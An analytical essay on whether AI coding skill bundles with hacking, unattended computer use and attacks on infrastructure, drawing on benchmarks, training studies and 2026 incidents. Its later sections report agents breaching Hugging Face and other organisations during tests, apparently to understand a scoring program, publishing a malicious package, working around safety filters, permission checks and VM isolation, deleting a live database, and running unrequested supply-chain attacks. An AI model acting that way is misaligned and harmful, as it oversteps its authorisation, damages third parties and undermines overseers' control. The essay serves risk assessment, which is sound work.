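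OpenAI's training history is more mixed. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work* reports the company's statement that GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model it had trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities. That release roughly separates OpenAI's models with such training from those without it, and the earlier models had already improved a great deal at hacking tasks. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag tasks rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November.

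GPT-5.1-Codex-Max belongs to OpenAI's line of programming models, so this is some of the best public evidence that training a model to code also improves its hacking ability. The score nearly tripled in three months, before OpenAI had, by its own account, trained any model directly to find vulnerabilities. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the two models differ in more than their programming training. The statement about GPT-5.3-Codex also doesn't rule out earlier training on other security tasks, such as contest puzzles.

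OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to get round its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card's short account of Astra's training mentions diverse data and reinforcement learning for reasoning, but no training in attack or in finding flaws. This omission doesn't rule out such training. OpenAI had trained one model to find vulnerabilities in February and had no obvious reason to leave such tasks out of later ones. Astra is therefore a poor test case for whether hacking skill emerges on its own.

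The general models that Wang and colleagues tested in spring 2026 give some support to the idea that hacking ability comes from deliberate training. With safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 exploited 54 vulnerabilities, against 15 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. We would expect a developer that had recently begun training on vulnerabilities to lead. But Mythos Preview, which Anthropic says had no such training, exploited 157, more than GPT-5.5's 120. Lee and Brumley also point out that ExploitGym runs each model through only one company's command-line tool, OpenAI's for OpenAI's models and Anthropic's for the Claude models, so the scores reflect the tools as well as the models.

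### Do good programmers make good hackers, among models?

If one cause drives many skills, a model that does well on one test should do well on most others. Epoch AI checked this with rank correlations on 15 benchmarks. To calculate a rank correlation, list the models from best to worst on each of two tests, and compare the lists. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. The usual formula is

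ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions on the two lists.

Epoch AI compared every pair of benchmarks that had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for two in different fields. So performance on a programming test predicts performance on a mathematics test nearly as well as it predicts performance on another programming test, as we would expect if the two skills had a common cause.

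Both figures are probably too high, because newer models beat older ones at almost everything. In a hypothetical example, two models are released in each of three years. Each year's pair beats all earlier models at both programming and hacking, but the better programmer in each pair is the worse hacker. Each model's rank then differs by one between the two skills, so the squared differences add up to 6 and the rank correlation is 1 − 36/210, or about 0.83. That is higher than Epoch AI's figure for tests in the same field, even though better programming always went with worse hacking among models of the same age. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering long periods with few data points show inflated correlations. The inflation also pushes all the figures towards 1, which can make the difference between 0.68 and 0.79 look smaller than it is.

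Comparing models released within a few months of each other removes most of this problem. OpenAI's launch page for Astra gives both programming and ExploitGym scores for five such models. FrontierCode is a programming benchmark, and Terminal-Bench tests longer tasks that a model does by typing commands.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 57.9% | 42.4% |
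| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50.9% | 55.8% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.5% | 37.3% | 30.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.5% | 44.5% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.4% | 52.6% | 22.0% |

The rank correlation with ExploitGym is −0.5 for FrontierCode and 0.6 for Terminal-Bench. Five models are far too few to establish either number, and the top three on FrontierCode are within 0.2 points of each other. The ExploitGym scores for the two Fable models come from Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI doesn't say that Opus 5's score came from such a version, so refusals may have lowered it. Still, the close relation between fields mostly disappears when the models are the same age. If anything, hacking ability correlated more with the ability to finish long tasks than with writing good code.

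There is better evidence for one particular common cause, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four measures of progress sped up when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The three were a general index, METR's time horizon for software tasks, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Progress was two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among earlier models. Epoch AI points out that the faster measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers have used reinforcement learning heavily because a computer can check the answers.

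WeirdML, the measure that didn't speed up, also tests coding. A model gets only five attempts to submit a working program and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at this set-up. But it has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. If the pattern is real, it counts against an explanation based on programming knowledge alone, because progress sped up in mathematics but not on this programming test. The improvement followed the training method more closely than the subject. However, other changes arrived at the same time, including more computing power per answer, so this doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

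### Training experiments

A controlled experiment can change a model's training while holding the rest of the model fixed, which correlations can't do. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment on deliberate cyber training in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*. They turned 658 old capture-the-flag challenges into isolated environments and had two existing models attempt them. From the successful attempts, they kept 486 records of what the model had typed, seen and reasoned at each step. They then trained three sizes of Qwen3, a family of freely available models, to imitate these records.

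| Qwen3 model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 13.3% | 18.9% |
| 14 billion parameters | 20.1% | 25.7% |
| 32 billion parameters | 22.0% | 31.9% |

The scores are averages over 323 challenges from three other collections, and the researchers had removed any overlap with the training set. After training, the largest model solved about 32 more challenges, half of them at high-school level. On Cybench's 40 professional tasks, it went from solving about two to solving about seven. Scores also rose fairly steadily as Zhuo and colleagues added records.

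Deliberate cyber training on only a few hundred examples raised the largest model's score by almost half. But before that training, the model could solve more than a fifth of the challenges, which is about two-thirds of its final score.

It is also uncertain what the models learned from the 486 records. Zhuo and colleagues say that freely available models lag behind at these contests because they lack training data from agents at work. The records may have taught security techniques, or they may have taught the models to keep using tools and trying again over as many as 40 turns, which ordinary programming exercises could also teach. In the second case, any developer who trains a model to fix bugs could get some of the gain from "cyber training".

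Security knowledge does seem to matter separately from programming skill. For 150 of the 658 challenges, the researchers gave the models hints taken from accounts by people who had solved them, with the answers removed. Six models then solved an average of 217 challenges, up from 168. If the hints caused the whole increase, they turned failure into success on about a third of the challenges that had them. A hint about the same challenge is a lot of help, but it supplies ideas rather than programming skill, and the models evidently often lacked those ideas.

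The paper's results for other models offer a weak check on direct transfer. Qwen2.5-Coder, an older model specialised for programming, scored 23.2% at 32 billion parameters, slightly above the untrained general Qwen3 model of the same size. At 14 billion parameters it scored 14.9%, well below the general model's 20.1%. Specialising in code evidently didn't make the model very good at hacking, but Qwen3 is from a newer generation and may simply be better at everything.

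A proper test of direct transfer would give three copies of one model equal amounts of extra training, one in programming, one in mathematics and one in security, and then measure all three on new hacking tasks. If the programming copy improved much more than the mathematics copy, the difference would be due to learning code specifically. CTF-Dojo covers only the security training. It shows that hacking practice improves hacking, as expected, and gives a rough idea of how much.

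### How much does specialised training add?

OpenAI now sells models whose training resembles a CTF-Dojo experiment on a far larger scale. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra that OpenAI trained further to find vulnerabilities, test how attackers could exploit them, and help fix them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym. Astra, the general model, scored 42.4%, about seven-eighths as much. Astra also beat the previous specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had scored 32.1% even with extra security training.

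Earlier pairs show that the difference isn't constant. The scores for GPT-5.5 come from TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber*.

| General model | ExploitGym | Specialised version | ExploitGym | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.95% | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% | 13.55 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 32.1% | 1.8 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | 6.1 points |

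In every pair, the general model's score is well over half the specialised model's. But the newer GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than GPT-5.5-Cyber, so OpenAI may have changed the test between them. For Astra, OpenAI used an updated version of the benchmark that keeps the model offline and stops it from installing extra software. Test conditions make a large difference to the scores. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, it succeeded on 120 of 898 tasks, or 13.4%, which is about half the score that OpenAI reports for the same model. OpenAI's version has 869 tasks, and OpenAI removed the time limit for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons down a column, but even the two tests in a row may not have been identical.

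Part of a specialised model's lead can also come from refusing less. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6-Cyber both to improve at specialised tasks and to refuse fewer of them (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). The model completed 95% of the sensitive requests, such as building exploit chains, in an internal test, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). OpenAI also says GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most security tasks even where Astra didn't refuse, so refusals can't explain the whole lead. But if they explain some of it, the extra training added even less skill than the 6.1 points suggest.

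However, the vulnerabilities that Astra failed to exploit are presumably the harder ones, and some may be impossible to exploit. Epoch AI assumes that only about 65% of ExploitGym's vulnerabilities allow the required exploit. If so, a perfect model would have scored 22.6 points more than Astra, and GPT-6 Cyber closed 6.1 points of that gap, or more than a quarter. The extra skill also has practical value. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox, after several generations of AI models had already helped to harden it.

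The biggest reason for caution is that the comparison measures only the last stage of training. If OpenAI gave Astra security tasks during its general training, as it had done with GPT-5.3-Codex, then some of the 42.4% also comes from deliberate cyber training. The small difference between the two models would then show that OpenAI had moved most of that training to an earlier stage, and would be weak evidence of what a model learns from programming alone.

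## Does coding skill bring the ability to operate a computer unaided?

Hacking skill is more dangerous in an AI that can work for days without a person to set up its tools and correct its mistakes. Coding skill brings much of that independence, because servers and cloud services take typed commands, and writing those is a kind of programming. Software made for office workers also requires a model to read the screen, click in the right place and cope with surprises. The best models now see and click well. Their main weakness is losing track of tasks that would take a person an hour or more, and coding skill alone doesn't fix that.

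### One expense claim, two routes

A model can operate a computer by typing commands and calling programming interfaces, which let one program send requests to another. It can also use the screen, looking at screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes.

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests models on 108 long computer tasks, including one familiar to many office workers, claiming back the cost of a trip. The rules are in a PDF, the receipts in an inbox, the charges in an online bank account, and some of the employee's details in an old report. The model must enter the claim in an outdated web portal. While it works, a new email changes what the claim should contain. There is also an inconsistency that only the user can resolve.

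| Step | By typed commands | Through the screen | Does coding skill help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the receipts | A script searches the whole inbox | Open messages one by one | A lot |
| Match them to bank charges | The script compares dates and amounts | Switch between windows and remember figures | A lot |
| Fill in the portal | Easy if it has a programming interface | Click through every field | Depends on the portal |
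| Notice the new email | Only if the script checks again | Only if the model looks again | Very little |
| Ask about the inconsistency | Requires judgement | Requires the same judgement | No |
| Check the finished claim | Compare the record with the rules | Read the final page | Partly |

A script could save dozens of clicks on the first two steps and wouldn't misread a figure, but it wouldn't help the model decide that the user needs to answer a question. In XLANG Lab's tests, models read the rules and checked the bank charges, but then submitted claims with wrong fields or missing documents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 kept track of much of the evidence across many screens, but lost the exact daily allowances and attachments before submitting the claim.

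### Screen work started far behind

In early 2025, models were much worse at using a screen than at programming. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared time horizons on nine benchmarks. It used a curve that relates a model's chance of success, p, to the time t that a task takes a person:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For benchmarks that published only an overall score, METR assumed a β of about 0.6, so that each doubling in task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. It then looked for the value of h that would produce the model's actual score.

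By this method, the best models in March 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software and reasoning tasks. On two benchmarks of web and desktop work, OSWorld and WebArena, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Horizons in both fields were growing at similar rates, which put screen work about two years behind. (A factor of 40 to 100 is between five and seven doublings, and software horizons were doubling about every four months.)

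METR warned that its estimate for OSWorld was especially uncertain, because it had only overall scores. The cause of the lag was also unclear. OSWorld's developers had traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. But models did about as badly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying structure as text, so trouble processing images couldn't be the whole explanation.

Clicking has since become a much smaller problem. The tasks in the original OSWorld take a person about two minutes, and human testers completed 72% of them. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) copies the official results on a revised version of the test. In August 2026 it listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% without any special channel for running code. The best system of any kind scored 90.2%, so extra tools can raise scores on short tasks only a little.

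### Long tasks and partial credit

The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as those in the original OSWorld. XLANG Lab built 31 websites for the tasks, including a bank and a team chat, and wrote messages that arrive while the model is working. Graders check each task's result at an average of 27 points. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a task counts as complete only if every check passes, while the partial score is the average share of checks passed.

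The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. For example, an expense claim with the wrong total could pass most of its checks and still be useless.

Later results are higher, but not all of them measure the same thing. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, publishes the *Computer Use* leaderboard. Steel.dev collects scores from several sources, including the developers' own.

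| Model | Who reported the score | Complete tasks | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | Snorkel AI | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, modified tasks and grading | Anthropic, via Steel.dev | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, offline tasks only | OpenAI | Not given | 72.6% |

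Snorkel AI lists two results for Opus 5 at the same setting and doesn't explain why they differ. Steel.dev warns that the benchmark's June and August releases have different tasks and grading, which may account for some of the difference.

OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for Astra on the subset of tasks that work without internet access, but this is a partial score, not the share of tasks Astra finished. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, runs with partial scores between 68% and 74% completed 31% to 39% of the tasks. Astra's completion rate is probably near that range, but this is a rough guess because the task sets differ.

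Even so, progress has been fast. If the two-year lag in METR's comparison had held, screen work would have reached a horizon of about 100 minutes in the spring of 2027. By November 2026, the best model was completing between 31% and 44% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which have a median length of 96 minutes. That is close to the schedule, though the comparison is loose because models can also open a terminal in OSWorld 2.0, and many do.

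XLANG Lab doubts that task length is a good enough guide. Among tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the models and 44% were hard. In one of these tasks, a pop-up advertisement keeps moving around a hotel booking page. The model takes a screenshot and works out where the close button is, but the button has moved by the time the model clicks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also says that METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that horizons probably vary greatly between fields. We therefore can't use METR's software horizons to estimate how long a model could run an office.

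### Replacing clicks with code

If a model is better at coding than at using a graphical interface, a natural solution is to have it click only when it can't do the job with code. *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai et al., 2025) does this by dividing the work among three agents. An Orchestrator breaks the task into parts and assigns each one. A Programmer writes and runs code, reads the output and tries again, while a GUI Operator handles whatever needs the screen. This is meant to avoid long sequences of clicks, any one of which could go wrong.

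Newer systems use the same combination. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that clicks, types and drags on a desktop and also runs commands on the same machine to inspect files or process long documents. Test designers are adopting the combination too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes WeaveBench, a benchmark with 114 tasks that mix the screen, typed commands, code and a browser.

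In XLANG Lab's study, models could choose between writing code and using the screen. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files, while Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on code and 37% on the screen. Both had partial scores of about 49%, but GPT-5.5 produced a quarter as much text. When both could send several actions at once, Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% when it had to send one action at a time. XLANG Lab cautions that it analysed one run per model and that the models differ in ability as well as style, so these figures can't show which style is better.

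The results show that coding is an efficient way to get most of an office task done. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both failed a task in which they had to record approved purchases in a spreadsheet while colleagues kept changing the rules by chat. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a row that it should have left alone. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a colleague's approval. Better programming might have prevented GPT-5.5's mistake, but it would not have prevented Opus 4.7's.

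Three recent models allow a crude check on whether the two skills improve together. OpenAI's launch page gives the following scores.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (typed commands) | ScreenSpot-Pro (finding things on a screen) | OSWorld 2.0, offline (partial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 76.9% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | Not given | 70.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 92.7% | 72.6% |

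The models rank in the same order on both work benchmarks, as we would expect if coding skill helped with office tasks or if something else improved both. But Astra leads Sol by about 21 points with typed commands and 16 points in finding things on the screen, and by only 7 points on OSWorld 2.0. Since OSWorld 2.0 combines these two skills, something else must be limiting performance on it.

### What long unattended work adds

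According to XLANG Lab, models usually failed because they dropped instructions, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, or submitted work without checking it. They seldom failed because they couldn't click or write code, which suggests that coding skill isn't the main limit. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

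Operating a computer unaided depends partly on planning and memory. In a task of several hundred steps, a model may need a figure that it read near the beginning. But a model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, and when that space fills up, older material is usually replaced with a summary, which may omit the figure. OpenAI has given Astra an experimental feature in Codex, its programming tool, that keeps notes and lets the model search its earlier work. OpenAI offers the feature for long debugging sessions and large code rewrites, but it would help an agent breaking into a network for two days just as much. In this case, coding and hacking abilities improve together because they use the same tool, whatever the model itself learned from programming.

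Error recovery is another weak point. Every model that XLANG Lab studied spent less than 7% of its effort on detecting and repairing its own mistakes. Recovery is easier in programming, because a crash usually produces an error message and a failed test shows what went wrong. But a web portal will usually accept an expense claim for the wrong amount.

That difference may explain why models can keep working longer when they use typed commands, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in its 15-hour runs on AISI's Zero Energy range. Hacking and AI experiments often give clear feedback too, so an AI could become good at long research projects and cyberattacks while remaining unreliable at long office tasks.

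An AI that had lost its developer's support would also have to get accounts, money and computing power, then install a working copy of itself and keep it running. Installing software on a rented server is ordinary programming work, but coding skill helps much less with the identity checks, payments and dealings with people that opening an account may involve.

AISI tests such component skills of self-replication separately. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI cautions that success in these simplified, controlled tests doesn't mean a model could replicate itself in the real world. Self-replication also requires every step to work, as does a whole attack on a cyber range. If five steps each worked 60% of the time, all five would succeed only about 8% of the time without retries. In real conditions, a bank or cloud company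 might notice the failures and close the account.

### Agents that acted without permission

Several incidents in 2026 showed what agents could already do outside a simulation. In the largest, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a hacking test. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

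In an independent investigation published on 26 August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring program worked.

The agents combined hacking, computer operation and a good deal of cooperation. The message board also gave them a shared record of their work, a kind of memory that single agents lacked in XLANG Lab's office tasks. They didn't have to find their own computing power, though, because OpenAI was supplying it for the test. An AI can therefore do serious damage before it can support itself, if its developer pays for its computing power and doesn't notice what it is doing.

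Anthropic's incidents also began as tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model got into three real organisations during evaluations that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. The earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July. Mythos 5 also wrote a malicious package and published it on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems that had no part in the test.

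Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a smaller case, in which Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its closed test environment to read files beyond it during outside testing. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. While monitoring its own staff's use, Anthropic also found the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks to finish the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Even so, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because the recent incidents had made the company less certain.

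Similar behaviour appeared in XLANG Lab's office tasks, although nobody had asked the models to hack anything. In about a third of 216 runs, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the user interface, and in about 14% they extracted information that the application kept hidden. Programming skill makes such shortcuts possible, and a model that aims mainly to finish the task has a reason to take them. Some side effects were mundane. One agent filled its computer's disk by downloading 372 megabytes of audio after detecting that only 398 megabytes were free.

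Test results conflict on whether newer models overstep less. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. AISI's tests produced the opposite ranking. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The simulated attack tampered with software that other people would install, and its targets were outside the scope of the task.

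## Does the bundle extend to power plants, networks and data centres?

The agents in the 2026 incidents all stayed inside computer systems. Whether an AI with the same skills could also disrupt infrastructure depends on how much of that infrastructure is software. Cloud services, networks and data centres run mostly on software, so an AI that programs and hacks well already has nearly everything it needs to interfere with them. In a power plant or waterworks, software operates physical equipment. Coding skill helps an attacker reach the controls, but using them to cause a particular kind of damage takes engineering knowledge, and some safeguards don't run on software.

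### Infrastructure that is software throughout

A company that rents computers from a cloud provider never sees the machines. Its engineers can write text files that describe how many servers they want and who may log in, and a program sets everything up to match. Anyone with administrator rights can also delete a whole service, on purpose or by mistake, by changing a few lines in those files.

An AI agent with those rights can therefore cause an outage without hacking anything. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it not to change anything. The agent needed only its access rights and an ordinary command. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating live databases from those used in development. One incident isn't enough to tell how often agents do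 this.

An attacker without administrator rights has to get them first. The two Astra models did this on AISI's Zero Energy range, where the goal was to control the Windows machines in a research network. That practically completes an attack on infrastructure of this kind, because an administrator can read, change or delete almost anything. However, Help Net Security reports that the simulated company kept all its systems on its own premises, while most real organisations rely on outside cloud services, including for checking who is logging in. The result is therefore good evidence about company networks but weaker evidence about the cloud.

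Cloud providers also rely on isolation. They run many customers' virtual machines (simulated computers) on one physical host, and no customer should be able to reach the host or another customer's machine. In April 2026, Mythos Preview couldn't exploit a flaw it had found in software that enforces this separation. By November, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models had combined several vulnerabilities to escape isolated virtual environments and run code on the hosts, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the two results probably involve different software, so comparing them doesn't show how much models have improved. But they suggest that isolation no longer reliably contains the best models.

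A data centre's servers and network run on software, while its power supply and cooling are physical equipment with their own control systems. An AI that took over every server in the building would therefore not necessarily control the cooling.

### An AI researcher starts with access

An AI that does research inside a laboratory already works on the infrastructure that runs it. Suppose a training run keeps stalling, and a developer asks an agent to find out why. The agent may have to read logs, restart machines, and change the program that divides computing power among experiments. The same permissions could let it stop someone else's experiment or assign more processors to its own.

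Useful coding skill is therefore hardest to separate from dangerous capability in the developer's own data centre. An outside attacker has to break in, but the developer gives its research agent access because the agent can't do its work otherwise. Repairing the system then takes the same skill as interfering with it. OpenAI has also used GPT-6 Cyber to help secure the infrastructure on which it trains its models. This is a sensible defensive use, but it requires a model to look for weaknesses in the machines that future models will run on.

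Developers can limit an agent's access, for instance by giving it a fixed share of the machines and requiring a person to approve changes to shared systems. These limits do not reduce the agent's ability. They also slow down the research, since the agent has to wait for approval, so a developer racing its rivals will be tempted to remove them.

### What it takes to cause a physical effect

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* describes operational technology as technology that controls physical systems capable of harming people or property. Its examples include dams, wastewater treatment and road traffic.

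A pumping station that fills a water tank is a simple case. A sensor measures the water level, and a small industrial computer, called a programmable logic controller, switches the pump on and off. Operators watch the readings on a screen. An attacker who wanted to flood the site by computer would need the following.

| Requirement | In the pumping station | Does coding skill supply it? |
|---|---|---|
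| Access | Get from the office network to the control network | Mostly |
| Recognising the equipment | Tell the pump's controller from printers and office servers | Partly, along with knowledge of industrial products |
| Understanding the process | Know how fast the tank fills and what happens when it is full | No, this takes engineering knowledge and facts about the site |
| An effect that safeguards don't stop | Overcome an overflow pipe, a hand-operated valve and an operator who goes to look | Very little |

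A model can get some of the missing knowledge from its general training data, which includes equipment manuals and engineering textbooks. That still counts as bundling, but it results from the breadth of the data rather than from training on programming. A model trained narrowly on code might lack much of this knowledge.

Attackers can also skip the hardest requirements if they only want to stop a plant. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a case at a food plant in which attackers changed the central controller's password and locked the operators out. In a separate case, attackers wiped a controller's configuration. Neither act obviously requires knowing how the plant makes its product. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*, a Turkish news report on attack planning by AI, points out that even a failed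 attack may halt operations, because control systems can react badly to unexpected traffic. Coding skill therefore brings an AI closer to causing a shutdown than to causing a chosen kind of damage.

### The "Cooling Tower" range

AISI has a cyber range called "Cooling Tower" for this kind of target, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026, although the same model could finish the much longer "The Last Ones".

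AISI explained that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range, so the attempts couldn't test how well it would have attacked the industrial equipment. They do show that even a model that is excellent at finding and exploiting flaws may fail to reach that equipment.

In May, AISI reported that a later version of the same model had completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. This shows that a general-purpose model can get through every stage of at least one simulated industrial attack without human help. With only ten attempts, the success rate is very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%.

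The newer version may not have been better at industrial work. If the April version could already have done the industrial steps, better skill in the IT sections could explain the whole change. Like "The Last Ones", the range was undefended, and the attacker started inside the network. Success there doesn't show whether a model could get into a working plant, avoid detection and overcome equipment designed to prevent accidents.

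### Tests on model plants

Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, tested OpenAI models on a mock power plant. The results appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber. Rob T. Lee, Dragos's chief AI officer, says the company told the model "almost nothing" about the plant. By his account, quoted by Help Net Security, the model separated the industrial equipment from the office systems on its own, then found two zero-days in engineering software that manages data for protective relays, the devices that trip a circuit breaker when they sense an electrical fault.

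The flaws exposed the relays' settings and the logic that decides when breakers trip. An attacker would need this information to understand how the plant protects itself. Reading a relay's settings is different from changing them, though, and Lee doesn't claim that the model opened a breaker or damaged anything. The wider set of tests included requests for unauthorised actions on devices, but his statement includes no results for those.

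His statement also calls the system only "a frontier model". ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) identifies it as GPT-6 Cyber and adds that OpenAI refined its safeguards after the tests. Neither account gives the number of runs or the failure rate, or mentions any outside check. OpenAI sells the model and Dragos sells protection against such attacks, so both benefit if people believe the result. The result is still plausible, because finding flaws in engineering software is similar to what these models do elsewhere.

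OpenAI's safety ratings don't establish how good its models are at industrial attacks. OpenAI rates a model "High" in cyber capability if it can either develop zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions, including industrial ones. A model could therefore earn that rating without any skill at industrial attacks.

The consulting firm Booz Allen reported a more ambitious test in October. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the firm built a model factory with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. It told the AI models how the network was divided into address ranges but gave them no engineering documents. The models achieved all eight objectives, and in the last test they took control of the arm and moved it. In one run, it took just over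 16 minutes to get from the outer boundary to the control zone.

The models also recovered from mistakes. One edited the wrong version of the operators' display, noticed that nothing had changed on the screens, then found the right version and replaced what the operators could see. This is ordinary debugging, so coding practice probably helped.

The test provides limited evidence about physical harm because the models had to wait for a person's approval before any physical action, and because moving a robotic arm through its own controls is much easier than pushing a process past its safety limits. A controller at first rejected a command to stop, and on one run a local setting blocked an attempt to start a motor remotely. The models often found another method when something blocked them, but they relied mainly on default passwords and the equipment's normal commands, so a plant with better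 passwords would have been harder to attack. Booz Allen also chose the objectives and ran the test in its own laboratory.

A larger study by Frenos, another security company, tested whether models could plan attacks on water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the best three of ten models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. But the plans sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. Yeniçağ, citing the news site Axios, puts the same three models' full success rate at only 17.9% to 31.9%. The lower figures are a better guide to danger, since an attack missing an essential step doesn't work. Even those figures come from supplied information and simulations, and Frenos says the study doesn't show that AI can choose targets or carry out attacks without human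 direction.

### Why the link to physical damage may be weak

Industrial sites differ from one another far more than copies of a web browser do. An exploit for Chrome may work on millions of computers, while two waterworks may have different pumps, controllers of different ages and wiring that only the local engineer understands. Much of what an attacker would need to know about a particular site isn't on the internet, so a model can't have learned it in training.

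But old equipment can also make the defender's job harder. POWER's *Project Glasswing* treats grid operators' decades-old control systems and slow patching as a weakness, because known flaws stay open for longer. Sites differ, but many use controllers from the same few manufacturers, whose manuals are often public. In Booz Allen's test, a single gateway had open connections to fourteen industrial devices, so the models didn't have to find a separate way into each one.

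The lack of practice is a more serious obstacle. A model learning to exploit a program can crash it, restart it and try again, and at one attempt per second it gets 86,400 attempts a day. A model practising on a tank that takes an hour to fill gets 24, and a mistake may break something that takes months to replace. Simulations help, but only as far as they match the real plant.

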